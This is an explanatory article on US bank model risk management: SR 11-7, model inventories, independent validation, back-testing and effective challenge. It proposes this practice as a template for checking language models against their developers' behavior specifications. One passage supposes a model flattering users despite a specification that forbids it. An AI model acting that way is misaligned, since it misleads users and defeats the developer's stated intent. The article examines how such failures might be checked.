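# Bank model risk management and independent validation as a template for reviewing AI behavior

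## What is model risk management, and why did banks build it?

Model risk management is how a bank keeps track of the quantitative models it relies on, has people other than their builders check them, and limits how its staff may use them. US banks developed it from the 1990s onward for models that price securities, score borrowers and estimate losses, and government supervisors set out their expectations in a series of guidance documents. The best known is SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued jointly in April 2011. Some companies that build language models now face a related task, because they have published statements of how their models should behave and somebody has to check whether the models behave that way.

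### What counts as a model

The usual definition of a model comes from the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the full text behind SR 11-7 ("the 2011 guidance"). It defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A model's input component brings in data and assumptions, its processing component turns them into estimates, and its reporting component puts the estimates into a form the business can use.

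A score that predicts whether a loan applicant will default is an everyday example. Its inputs are facts such as income, existing debts and past late payments, plus the assumption that future borrowers will resemble past ones. The processing part is a formula whose weights a statistician estimated from earlier borrowers' records. The report is what the loan officer receives, perhaps a 4 percent chance of default within two years and a note on the kinds of applicant for whom the estimate is unreliable. Banks already routinely used models for credit scoring when the OCC issued *Model Validation* (2000), a bulletin on how banks should check their models.

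The 2011 definition allowed a model's inputs to include expert judgment, provided that the output was a quantity. It excluded methods with a purely qualitative output, but the agencies added in a footnote that banks should control those rigorously too.

Every model simplifies, partly on purpose, and how good it is depends on what it is used for. Accuracy matters for a forecast, while a model that ranks risks needs to distinguish worse risks from better ones. A default model can rank applicants well without being accurate. If it rates safe applicants above risky ones but estimates everyone's chance of default at half the true figure, a bank can still use it to decide whom to refuse, but would underestimate its losses if it used those estimates to set interest rates.

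### Two sources of model risk

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on model outputs that are wrong or misused. The harm can be a financial loss, a poor business decision or damage to the bank's reputation. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a short letter introducing the full guidance, traced the risk to two main sources.

One source of model risk is a model that is wrong. Its builders may have chosen a poor theory, drawn an unrepresentative sample, made a coding mistake, used bad data, or simplified a hard calculation in a way that made the result inaccurate. For example, a default score goes wrong if its builders estimated it only on years when few people lost their jobs.

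The other risk is that a bank uses a sound model incorrectly. A score built on data from salaried borrowers may be accurate for them but useless for the self-employed. The bank might choose to apply the score to a new product, or its customers might change without it noticing. Checking the code would not reveal the problem, because the code has no error. To find it, someone has to compare a record of the model's intended use with what loan officers are doing. A bank can also misread a model's output. The OCC observed in 2000 that decision makers often took a model's risk estimate for the worst case, when the bank could plausibly lose more.

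According to the Federal Reserve and the OCC, model risk grows with a model's complexity, uncertainty about its inputs, the breadth of its use and the size of its potential impact. Risk also accumulates across models, because models that share a dataset or an assumption can fail together. The agencies did not believe that checking could eliminate the risk, so they also wanted banks to limit the use of models, monitor their performance and draw on other information.

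### From validation to model risk management

*Model Risk and the Great Financial Crisis* (Brown, McGourty and Schuermann, 2015) traces the regulatory history back to 1996, when an amendment to the Basel capital accord, the international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, allowed banks to use models to calculate the capital they needed against trading losses. The term "model risk" does not appear in the amendment.

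Two years later the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed. The estimated risk of one of its typical trades depended heavily on a single input, the correlation between corporate debt and US Treasuries. The fund bought corporate debt and sold Treasuries short as a hedge, which works as long as the two move closely together. It assumed a correlation of around 96 percent, which implied a monthly volatility of about 8.1 percent for the position. At a correlation of 90 percent, the volatility would have been 13.6 percent, and at 85 percent it would have been 19.2 percent. The correlation had been as low as 75 percent in 1992. Brown and colleagues take these figures from an analysis by the economist Philippe Jorion.

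Banks began setting up independent validation units in the mid to late 1990s, and the OCC issued its bulletin in May 2000. It had seen several cases in which bank managers relied on wrong estimates or read too much into a model's results, seriously hurting profits and reputation. In many more cases, banks had escaped large losses only by luck. The OCC also worried that staff could use models to hide things, since a modest change in the assumed volatility of interest rates could make a bank's exposure look smaller or a derivative look more valuable, and senior managers would be unlikely to spot it. So the OCC wanted the people who checked a model to be as independent as possible of the people who built it. It wanted banks to apply the same principles to models they bought from vendors, and rejected the idea that those had already "met the market test".

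Despite the bulletin, banks got into trouble in the financial crisis of 2007-2009. Beforehand, they had pooled large numbers of loans and sold slices of the pools, called tranches, which absorbed losses in a fixed order. The value of a tranche depends heavily on how likely the loans are to default together. The common tool for estimating this was the Gaussian copula, a formula that treated the correlation between defaults as constant. Confidence in such models was high enough that one tranche of subprime mortgages mentioned by Brown and colleagues had its own credit rating, though it was only 0.7 percentage points wide.

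The formula's weaknesses were known. Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, told investment banks that it was unsuitable for valuation or risk management. He also described a test for the problem. If pricing two sets of tranches from the same pool requires very different values for the pool's correlation, the model is not appropriate. In May 2005, after a downgrade of General Motors, hedging by the formula slightly increased traders' losses. Brown and colleagues conclude that the risks in these models were recognized but that banks failed to manage them. If they are right, better mathematics would not have been enough, because the banks also lacked anyone with the authority to restrict a model with known faults.

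Banks' own estimates of the capital they needed also performed badly. Banks typically set these so that their chance of failure would be about 0.05 percent a year, or one year in 2,000. Of 16 institutions that had published such estimates, four lost at least one and a half times the estimated amount in their worst year of the crisis. The comparison comes from Oliver Wyman, the consulting firm where Brown and colleagues work. The sample is small and the losses were hardly independent of one another, but four in 16 is still far more than one in 2,000. Because banks treated the estimates as internal, supervisors had never put the models behind them through a standardized, formal review.

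In the Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), supervisors from seven countries reported finding arrangements that gave risk takers status and influence at the expense of independent risk managers. The supervisors had also asked 20 large financial firms to rate their own practices against published recommendations. The firms generally reported full or partial compliance, but the supervisors judged these answers too positive overall. The exercise covered risk management as a whole, with much attention to funding, so it is evidence about self-assessment in general and only indirectly about models.

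In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance that replaced the 2000 bulletin. The OCC told national banks in *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011) that validation remained at the core, but the agencies expanded the guidance to cover how banks develop and use models and how boards and senior managers oversee them. They also made "effective challenge" a guiding principle, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed.

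By 2015, Brown and colleagues reported, it was not uncommon for a large bank to have developed 50 to 150 models solely for the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which estimate how banks would fare in a severe recession. Validating one model took four to eight weeks. Banks hired so many people to manage model risk that these groups were approaching the size of the groups that built the models.

The third federal supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted the guidance in June 2017 to make supervision more consistent across the agencies. In *Adoption of Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017), the FDIC said it did not expect the guidance to apply to banks with less than $1 billion in assets unless their use of models was significant, complex or risky. *Is Your Bank Ready for New Model Risk Guidance?* (Levonian, Kiritz and Ravitz, 2017) noted that, even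 before this formal adoption, the FDIC was using the guidance to supervise its bigger and more complex banks. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with SR 26-2, which does not cover generative and agentic AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

### What supervisors and examiners do

A bank supervisor is a government agency that oversees whether banks manage their risks and hold enough financial resources. In an examination, its employees, called examiners, choose what to look at, read the bank's documents, test some of its processes, interview its staff and report their assessment in writing. They do not run the bank, according to the Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision*, and they do not take over the validation of its models. The bank's own validators examine the models, and the examiners can examine how well the bank does that work.

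When examiners find a weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a confidential finding that requires the bank's management to correct the problem. They typically check later whether the correction works. A bank that fails to act may receive a lower supervisory rating or, as the Federal Reserve explains, face an enforcement action.

A regulation legally binds banks, whereas guidance describes what supervisors expect and gives examples of practices they consider sound. The Federal Reserve added this distinction to its regulations in *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), after petitioners representing financial institutions asked the agencies for a binding rule. Under the rule, examiners do not criticize a bank merely for departing from guidance, though they may cite guidance as an example of safe conduct. Two public interest groups opposed the rule, and one argument against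 it was that banks would feel freer to ignore guidance.

Guidance could still affect enforcement indirectly, because federal law lets the agencies act against an "unsafe or unsound practice", and the OCC wrote in 2000 that managing a bank's risks with unvalidated models was potentially one. The OCC and the FDIC have since narrowed what counts as such a practice. Under their joint rule of August 2026, which the OCC summarized in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a practice qualifies only if it is contrary to accepted standards of prudent operation and has materially harmed the bank's finances, is likely to do so, or is likely to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk of loss.

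The rule sets a somewhat lower standard for a matter requiring attention. Examiners can issue one only if they reasonably expect such harm, the harm has already happened, or there has been an actual violation of banking law. A gap in a model's documentation would ordinarily meet neither standard. The rule takes effect on November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), and the Federal Reserve is not a party to it.

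### The same question about a language model

A behavior specification is a developer's written statement of how its language model should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is a constitution for Claude, its family of models. Under the January 2026 version of the constitution, Claude must never deny being an AI to a person who sincerely and directly asks, even when a business has given it a persona with another name. The Model Spec's provision against flattery is that when a question has an objective answer, the facts in the model's reply should not vary with the user's phrasing, and the model should not change its position solely to agree with the user.

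Provisions like these partly fill the role of a bank's record of what a model is for, and both sources of model risk have rough counterparts in AI. A model may flatter users even though its developer has written that it should not, or a business may use a well-behaved model for something the developer never considered. The comparison is looser when checking results. A bank can wait two years and count how many borrowers defaulted, but a person or another model has to judge whether an answer was slanted toward the user's opinion.

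The developer of a language model writes its specification, trains the model and decides when to release it. The OCC would not have wanted a bank's model builders to be the only judges of their own work, and the same concern raises the question of who should check that a language model behaves as its specification describes, and how. One option is independent validation, as banks practice it. Another is attestation, an accounting practice in which an independent practitioner reports a conclusion on a subject or claim, measured against stated criteria, for others to rely on. For example, a developer might claim that its model follows its specification, and customers, investors or public authorities could rely on the practitioner's report.

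## How does a bank validate a model against its intended use?

Validation starts from a written account of what a model is for. Suppose a bank wants a model to help it decide whether to make personal loans. Before the developers collect any data, they write a statement of purpose. It might name the product (unsecured loans of up to $25,000), the applicants (salaried US residents), the output (a probability of default over two years) and the decision that the estimate supports (whether to lend, but not what interest rate to charge). The Federal Reserve and OCC expected development to begin with such a statement, and they kept the idea in the 2026 guidance they wrote with the FDIC.

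Validators use the statement to choose their tests. For this model, they will mainly check how well it ranks applicants, since the bank will use it only to decide whom to refuse.

### Inventory and risk rating

The bank then enters the model in its inventory, a register of models that are in use, under development or recently retired. Each line of business may keep its own register, but the Federal Reserve and OCC also wanted one party to maintain a firm-wide list so that the bank could judge its overall model risk. An entry covers the model's purpose, inputs, outputs and any restrictions on its use. It also names the people responsible for developing and validating the model, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid.

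The entry records the model's actual or expected use separately from the purpose the developers designed it for. Comparing the two can reveal misuse, such as scoring self-employed applicants with this model. If the bank builds a variant for car loans that needs its own validation, the variant gets its own entry, with a cross-reference to the original.

In a 2021 handbook for its examiners that accompanies the 2011 guidance, the OCC suggested further items for the inventory, including whether a model uses another model's output as an input. For example, the default model's estimates might feed a second model that calculates how much money the bank should set aside for bad loans, so an error in the first would spread to the second.

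A large bank has too many models to examine them all equally closely, so it rates them by risk. According to the OCC's handbook, the ratings often depend on a model's complexity, the uncertainty of its estimates, its data, its links to other models and its materiality, meaning how much the bank has at stake in its use. Banks typically use the ratings to decide how often and how thoroughly to validate each model.

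In their 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC divide materiality into exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much a model's output matters to the bank's decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. Purpose is a matter of judgment. The agencies generally consider a model riskier if it helps a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. A model that decides on $3 billion of loans would rate high, while one that picks which customers receive a brochure would probably rate low. If a bank deems a model immaterial, it can limit its work to identifying the model, monitoring its performance and watching for conditions that would make it material. Getting the rating right matters because a model rated too low may never receive the examination that would expose the mistake.

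### What the developers provide

The developers write documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works and what its assumptions and limits are. For the default model, they would explain which past loans they studied, which they left out and why, how they estimated the formula, and what other methods they considered. If they lacked some information and substituted something related, such as the local unemployment rate for an applicant's own job security, the Federal Reserve and OCC expected them to identify the substitute and justify it.

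Before handing the model over, the developers also test its accuracy and stability, run it on a wide range of inputs, including extreme ones, and look for situations where it performs poorly. The agencies cautioned that statistical tests on a sample often cannot clearly reject a false hypothesis or confirm a true one, so they wanted banks to apply several tests with different strengths.

The OCC added that sound documentation typically includes a plan for monitoring the model, with performance thresholds and the reasons for them. A threshold is a value or range that determines whether the bank accepts the model's performance. For example, the bank might decide to investigate if actual defaults exceed the forecast by 20%. It helps to set the threshold before the model enters use, because someone who has seen the results can pick one they know the model meets.

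### Conceptual soundness

In the 2011 guidance, validation had three core elements: evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. Evaluating conceptual soundness means judging whether the developers had good reasons for the model's design, assumptions and data, given its intended use. The bank can do most of this work before it uses the model to make loans.

Validators, who work independently of the developers, start with the developers' evidence and add analysis and tests where they find it lacking. They examine the key assumptions and the choice of variables, and how much each affects the output. They also check whether the data represent the bank's customers. The Federal Reserve and OCC considered this check especially important when a bank uses outside data or applies a model to a new product. If the developers of the default model had bought loan records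 from a lender in another region, the validators would ask how those borrowers differed from the bank's own.

Validators also compare the model with alternatives. They might fit a simpler formula to the same loan records and see how well it ranks applicants. If the more complex model does only slightly better, they have reason to question it, since complexity adds to model risk.

In sensitivity analysis, validators change an input or a parameter slightly and see how far the output moves. If they reduce every applicant's income by 1 percent, an increase in the average estimated chance of default from 4.0 to 4.1 percent would seem reasonable, but a jump to 7 percent would suggest the model is unstable. They also change several inputs at once, because a model may produce reasonable estimates when only income falls or only debt rises, but strange ones when both happen together.

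Stress testing uses a much wider range of values, including extremes, to find the boundaries within which the model works. For example, validators might raise the unemployment rate in steps from 4 to 15 percent and find that above 9 percent the estimates stop rising, because the developers had no data from such a period. The agencies say the bank's managers can then modify the model, rely on it less, limit its use or develop a new approach.

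Developers sometimes deal with uncertainty by making a model's estimates deliberately cautious. The agencies accepted this but wanted banks to define and measure the caution instead of merely claiming it. If developers estimated a 4 percent default rate from good years, raising it to 5 percent would help little in a recession that pushed the rate to 8 percent, though it may look prudent. The agencies also worried that banks would add a margin of safety instead of improving the model, and that users would start to discount estimates that were always too pessimistic.

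Conceptual soundness is harder to evaluate when nobody can easily explain how a model reaches its results. The OCC noted in 2021 that this could happen with artificial intelligence methods. It said that the explanation a bank needs depends on how it uses the model, and that significant decisions, such as whether to grant credit, call for a thorough understanding of how the model reached its conclusions. In 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC allowed more room for indirect evidence, writing that for some models, measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind the model.

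### The validation report and the decision

The validators put their findings in a report. According to the Federal Reserve and OCC, an effective report opens with a clear summary of the model, its purpose, the validation results, the main limitations and the key assumptions. The validators also explain which aspects of the model they reviewed, point out potential weaknesses under a range of economic conditions, and say whether the bank needs to adjust the model or add other controls.

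For the default model, the validators might conclude that it ranks salaried applicants well, that it underestimates defaults when unemployment is above 9 percent, and that they have no evidence about self-employed applicants. The bank could then approve it for salaried applicants only and require a new review if unemployment rises above 8 percent. Such an approval covers the model only for a specific use, so scoring self-employed applicants would require more validation even if the formula stayed the same.

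If validators found significant deficiencies, the agencies expected the bank to keep the model out of use or allow it only under very tight constraints until the problems were resolved. For example, the bank might cap the size of loans the model can approve and have a loan officer review each decision. If the deficiencies are too severe to fix within the model's framework, the bank should reject the model.

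Sometimes a bank cannot finish validation in time, for example because it may have no data for a new product. The agencies wanted the bank to document the gap, tell users and senior managers, and compensate with other controls. The staff who control model risk could also grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation procedures, with deadlines and limits on use. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC wrote in 2026 that validation generally comes before first use, but they gave "an urgent business need" as an example of a reason for using a model sooner. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform the people concerned, and consider restricting the model or monitoring it more closely.

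A temporary exception can easily become permanent if nobody tracks it. The OCC listed figures that a bank's reports on model risk may include, such as the number of models with provisional approvals, with overdue validations, or in use without any validation. These figures let directors see how much of the bank's business depends on models whose checks are unfinished.

### Ongoing monitoring

Once the model is in use, the bank monitors whether it still works as intended and whether staff still use it as intended. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted the monitoring to include process verification, benchmarking, and analysis of cases in which staff overrode the model.

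Process verification means checking that every component of the model works as designed. For the default model, staff would confirm that the income figures entering the model are complete and in the right units, that the code is the version the bank approved, and that the scores on loan officers' screens match the model's output. The agencies expected banks to log all code changes and to prevent anyone without approval from making them. They considered spreadsheets and other user-built tools particularly prone to error.

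In benchmarking, the bank compares the model's inputs and outputs with those from another source, such as a vendor's model or data from a credit bureau. If the bank's model gives a group of applicants a 4 percent chance of default and the benchmark gives them 7 percent, staff investigate the difference. The difference does not prove the bank's model wrong, since the benchmark is also a prediction. Agreement provides some reassurance, but two models built on similar data could make the same error.

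A user overrides a model by ignoring, changing or reversing its output on the basis of expert judgment. The agencies saw overrides as a sign that a model had limitations or was in some respect not performing as intended. They wanted banks to record the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases turned out. If overrides are frequent or consistently improve on the model's results, the model probably needs revision.

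Suppose the default model scores 10,000 applicants in a year and loan officers override it 600 times. In 400 cases, they lend to people the model scored too low to approve, and 16 of these borrowers, or 4 percent, later default. If the model had predicted a 12 percent default rate for the group, the officers evidently knew something the model did not take into account. Their notes might show that most of these applicants had just finished medical training, in which case the developers could add a variable for it. The other 200 overrides are harder to judge because the officers refused people the model scored high enough to approve, and the bank cannot observe whether they would have repaid.

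Banks also make systematic adjustments, which the OCC calls overlays. A bank might add one percentage point to every estimate in a region where a large employer is closing. The OCC expected banks to justify overlays, review them, test them against outcomes, and show the model's results with and without them. Otherwise an overlay can hide a flaw in a model and leave it unrepaired for years.

### Outcomes analysis

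Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. The right comparison depends on the model's purpose. To test ranking, the bank can sort borrowers into ten groups by estimated risk and check whether defaults rise steadily from the safest group to the riskiest. To test accuracy, it can compare the predicted number of defaults in each group with the actual number.

Back-testing is the best-known form of outcomes analysis. The Federal Reserve and OCC defined it as comparing forecasts with actual outcomes over a period not used to build the model, with observations that match the forecast's horizon. Developers often test a model on a holdout sample, which is data they set aside while building it. The agencies considered this useful but no substitute for back-testing. A random holdout sample comes from the same years as the rest of the data, so testing on it gives little information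 about how the model will perform when conditions change.

The model forecasts defaults over two years, so the bank has to wait at least that long for a proper back-test, and longer to accumulate several groups of loans. The agencies wanted banks to use early-warning measures soon after introducing a model. For example, the bank could track the share of borrowers who miss a payment in their first three months. If that share is twice as high as among earlier borrowers with the same scores, there may be a problem, though some of those borrowers will catch up. The agencies still expected banks to do a back-test over the full period later.

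### A back-test in numbers

Trading provides a clearer example of back-testing because results are available every day. Value-at-risk, or VaR, is an estimate of how much a bank could lose on its positions over a given period, at a stated level of confidence. If a bank's one-day VaR is $10 million at 99 percent confidence, it expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in 100. A day when the loss exceeds VaR is called an exception.

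Supervisors have long judged such models by counting exceptions. The method comes from *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), published by the Basel Committee, the international body that sets capital standards for banks. Every quarter, a bank counts its exceptions over the previous twelve months, or about 250 trading days. A correct model should produce 2.5 on average, though the count varies by chance.

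If each day is independent of the others, the count follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is

P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*)

Here *p* is the true probability of an exception on any one day, and C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. For a correct model, *p* is 0.01. The probability of no exceptions is 0.99^250, or 8.1 percent, and the probability of exactly one is 250 × 0.01 × 0.99^249, or 20.5 percent. The table shows the probabilities for up to four exceptions, both for a correct model and for a faulty model whose true rate is 2 percent.

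| Exceptions in 250 days | Correct model (1% true rate) | Faulty model (2% true rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 13.4% | 17.7% |
| Total, 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 56.1% |

If a supervisor rejects any model with five or more exceptions, a correct model will fail 10.8 percent of the time. The faulty model, which produces exceptions twice as often as it should, will pass 43.9 percent of the time. Both figures match those in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. The test's power, meaning its probability of detecting the faulty model, is therefore only about 56 percent after a year of daily data.

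Moving the threshold does not solve the problem. If the supervisor rejects models with four or more exceptions, the faulty model passes 26.2 percent of the time, but a correct model fails 24.2 percent of the time. With a threshold of seven, a correct model fails 1.4 percent of the time, but the faulty one passes 76.4 percent. The test is better at detecting larger errors. With a threshold of five, a model with a true exception rate of 3 percent passes 12.8 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 5 percent passes 0.5 percent of the time.

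An error of one or two percentage points in the exception rate can mean that a model considerably understates risk. The Basel Committee calculated that if trading results follow a normal distribution, a measure that covers 99 percent of outcomes is nearly 25 percent larger than one that covers 97 percent.

Because no single threshold works well, the Committee divided the results into three zones. Models with up to four exceptions fall in the green zone, where supervisors ordinarily take no action. Five to nine exceptions put a model in the amber zone (yellow in the 1996 text), since either a correct or a faulty model could produce that many. Ten or more put it in the red zone, because a correct model would produce that many only about three times in 10,000. The Committee wrote that a supervisor who accepts green-zone results has only a small chance of accepting an inaccurate model. This is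 true for models that are badly wrong, but a model with a true exception rate of 2 percent would still land in the green zone 43.9 percent of the time.

A bank with more exceptions has to hold more capital. Under the Basel Committee's current standard, *Internal models approach*, supervisors multiply the capital figure from a bank's model by 1.50 in the green zone, by 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone and by 2.00 in the red zone. In the red zone, they may also forbid the bank to use the model. The step from 1.50 to 1.70 raises the requirement by about 13 percent, which is roughly the increase needed to turn a measure with 98 percent coverage into one with 99 percent, again assuming a normal distribution. Trading desks are also tested individually, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99 percent level must calculate its capital by the supervisors' standard method instead of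 the bank's model.

Under the Committee's 1996 framework, supervisors would presume that a bank needed more capital if its model fell in the yellow zone, unless the bank could show that the model was fundamentally sound. The bank therefore had to document and explain each exception. Some exceptions might come from errors that cast doubt on the model's basic integrity, such as an overseas office reporting its positions incorrectly or a programmer dividing by 250 instead of 225. Others might come from bad luck or an unusual jump in the markets. The bank could also run separate back-tests on parts of its trading to trace a problem to its source.

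More data would help. Over 1,000 trading days, or about four years, the amber zone would start at 15 exceptions under the Committee's rule for setting the zones. A correct model would then reach it about 8 percent of the time, and the model with a 2 percent rate would stay below it only about 10 percent of the time. But few banks would want to wait four years to learn that a model is faulty, and by then both the model and the markets would probably have changed.

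The arithmetic also depends on exceptions being independent from day to day, but a sudden change in market conditions can cause several within a few weeks. The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore advised banks to look for clusters of exceptions and test other percentiles, as well as count how often losses exceeded a single VaR figure.

Dependence between defaults is a more serious problem for the default model. Suppose the bank makes 10,000 loans in a year and the model predicts a 4 percent default rate, or 400 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation would be about 20, and 460 defaults would be strong evidence against the model. But borrowers tend to lose their jobs together in recessions, so the extra 60 defaults might only mean that the economy had a bad year. In that respect, a year of loans is closer to one observation than to 10,000, and a back-test can be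 less powerful than the number of loans suggests.

The definition of the outcome can also distort a back-test. A bank's actual trading profit includes fees, which can hide losses that the VaR model did not predict, and the results of trades made during the day, which the model does not cover. The Basel Committee has banks repeat the test with a hypothetical profit or loss, calculated as if the previous evening's positions had not changed. Supervisors use whichever test gives more exceptions.

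### Review, changes and retirement

Under the 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC expected banks to review each model at least once a year. The review could confirm the earlier validation, update it or call for more work. The agencies also considered it good practice to validate every model in full at some fixed interval. In the 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC set no interval and wrote that timing and frequency vary with a model's purpose and method, how often it changes, and practical constraints.

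A bank must validate a material change to a model before it uses the new version. If the developers of the default model add a variable for medical training, the bank can test the old and new versions on the same borrowers and compare their forecasts with the actual defaults. The 2011 guidance called this parallel outcomes analysis. If the new version does no better than the old one, it probably needs more work before it can replace the old one. The bank's own managers judge whether a change is material, which gives a business unit in a hurry a reason to describe its change as minor.

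Eventually the bank stops using the model, perhaps because its forecasts have repeatedly fallen outside the acceptable range or the bank no longer offers the product. The bank marks the model as retired in the inventory but keeps the entry for a time. Staff also need to find any models that depended on its output. In this example, the model that calculates reserves for bad loans would need a new source of default estimates.

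### Models from vendors

Many banks buy models instead of building them, and a vendor may refuse to reveal its code or the details of its method. The Federal Reserve and OCC kept the OCC's position from 2000 that the same principles apply to these models, though they accepted some changes to the process. A bank that buys a model to predict borrower default should ask the vendor for evidence about its design and intended use, for test results, and for a clear account of its assumptions and limitations, including situations where its use could be problematic. The bank should also find out what data the vendor used and how closely the borrowers in that data resemble the bank's own.

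The bank then has to validate its own use of the model. Without access to the code, it can rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, which need only inputs and outputs. Validators could submit thousands of invented applications, changing one item at a time, and record how the scores change. They could also score past customers with both the vendor's model and a simple one of their own, and investigate the cases where the scores differ most. These tests can show that the model gives similar applicants very different scores or ignores an important fact. They reveal much less about kinds of input that nobody thought to try.

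Once the model is in use, the bank compares the model's estimates with the outcomes of its own loans. A score that a vendor has shown to work well on average across a hundred lenders could work much worse for a bank whose borrowers mostly work in one industry. If the bank has adjusted the vendor's model, for instance by changing the score below which it refuses a loan, it should document and justify the adjustment as part of the validation.

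The agencies also expected vendors to monitor their models, disclose the results to clients and make updates where appropriate. An update can change the scores without any action by the bank, so validators have good reason to keep their test applications and rerun them on each new version. The bank needs enough knowledge of the model to manage without the vendor, and a contingency plan in case the vendor stops supporting the model or goes out of business.

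## What makes a challenge effective, and who checks the validators?

Validation improves a bank's decisions only if the validators look for faults, recognize them and can get the bank to act on them. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence".

Incentives are the validators' reasons to report a problem rather than overlook it. The agencies thought these were stronger when validators worked separately from developers and when the bank's pay and culture supported criticism. Competence means technical knowledge, modeling skill and familiarity with the business that uses the model. Influence is the ability to get a problem fixed, and it comes from explicit authority, standing within the bank and senior managers' support.

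Mark Levonian of the OCC broke these conditions down further in October 2011 slides, which appear in Gardner's presentation *Managing Model Risk* (2011). He listed functional independence under incentives but reporting lines under influence. A validation unit can be fully separate from the developers and still report to someone too junior to stop a model.

### A challenge with one condition missing

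Suppose the bank building the default model once gave easier repayment terms to 800 struggling borrowers, most of whom had heavy credit card debt. The developers counted these borrowers as having repaid. The model therefore gives card debt too little weight and ranks applicants with a lot of it as safer than they are.

If all three conditions hold, a validator who knows consumer lending asks how the developers treated loans with changed terms. She reclassifies the 800 loans as defaults, re-estimates the formula and shows that the ranking changes. The head of model risk then withholds approval until the developers correct the data.

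The result is different if the validator reports to the head of lending and gets a bonus that depends on loan volume. She notices the 800 loans, but a delay would cost her money, so she mentions them deep in her report as a minor limitation.

A validator with good incentives may lack competence. For example, a conscientious validator with no stake in the launch may have worked only on trading models. He might confirm that a credit model's code reproduces the developers' figures, then approve the model because he does not know that lenders sometimes ease a borrower's terms to avoid a default.

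A validator who understands the problem and reports it can still be overruled. For example, she recommends holding a model back, but the head of lending, who outranks everyone in her unit, launches it on schedule. Her finding is still unresolved two years later, when borrowers start to default.

The bank makes the same bad loans in all three cases, but only the validator who lost the argument leaves a written objection that an auditor can find. The other two leave favorable reports, and only a reader who knows consumer lending would see what was wrong with them. Brown and colleagues' account of the financial crisis, in which banks recognized the risks in their models but failed to manage them, mostly fits the case in which the validator lacked influence.

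### What independence means

The Federal Reserve and OCC generally wanted validators who neither developed nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. This independence is meant to give validators a reason to be critical, and the agencies said it is "not an end in itself". Separate reporting lines can help, but the agencies wanted banks to judge independence by actions and outcomes, since there may be other ways to prevent bias.

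Developers can therefore do some of the validation work. They have the data and working code, so they may be the best people to run thousands of sensitivity tests on the default model. The agencies considered it essential that an independent party then review this work critically and do more of its own. That reviewer could ask why the developers varied income but never card debt, repeat a sample of their tests, and add the missing ones.

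The agencies suggested judging the whole process by how clear the documentation is, what problems objective reviewers found and what managers did about them. They also suggested tying validators' pay and performance evaluations to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased their reviews were. This is difficult to do well because paying for each completed validation rewards speed, while paying for each finding rewards trivial complaints. Someone competent therefore has to read the reports and assess them.

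Competence can also conflict with independence. The OCC observed in its 2021 handbook that the people who lead development and validation typically have very similar technical skills. They may consult each other informally, which could jeopardize the independence of both groups. If a developer explains over lunch why the 800 loans count as repaid, the validator may accept the explanation without testing it. The OCC still wanted the groups to communicate, because validators need information that only the developers have.

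In a small bank, one manager may be in charge of both the developers and the validators. The OCC described an additional control for this situation. When the two groups disagree, as they might about the 800 loans, a management committee votes on the issue and the manager they share typically abstains. But that manager may still influence the validators' pay and promotion, which could discourage them from raising a disagreement.

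### Challenge from a model's users

The people who use a model every day also find faults in it. The Federal Reserve and OCC valued this because users generally know the business and want models that work. A manager who dislikes a model's results may press the developers to justify their assumptions, and the agencies considered this pressure healthy if it was constructive.

However, the agencies did not want banks to rely on users alone. Users may say little if a model barely affects their results, if correcting it would hurt their line of business, or if they think change is too expensive or difficult. They focus on whatever affects their measured performance or pay, so they can ignore the rest of the model, and they are less likely to question results that benefit them. The agencies added that users may wrongly conclude that a model has little risk because decisions based on it seem to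 be turning out well.

Even when users report real errors, fixing only the ones they report can make a model more biased. Suppose the default model has ten errors of similar size, five that make it too strict and five that make it too lenient. Loan officers lose business because of the strict errors, so they report four of those but only one of the lenient ones. After the developers fix those five, one strict error and four lenient ones remain. The model has half as many errors, but the original ten roughly canceled out, while the remaining five mostly lead the bank to make risky loans.

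This is why the agencies wanted banks to consider the motives behind users' comments and to seek criticism from people outside the line of business. The OCC also had its examiners check whether banks had an adequate process for handling users' feedback.

### Who does what

The 2011 guidance divides the work into ownership, controls and compliance. A model's owner is usually in the business unit that uses it, which for the default model would be consumer lending. The owner is accountable for the model's use and performance, including whether it has been validated and approved. The owner also has to report new or changed models promptly and give the validators the information they need. The validators therefore depend partly on a person they may have to criticize, since they cannot examine a model they have not heard about.

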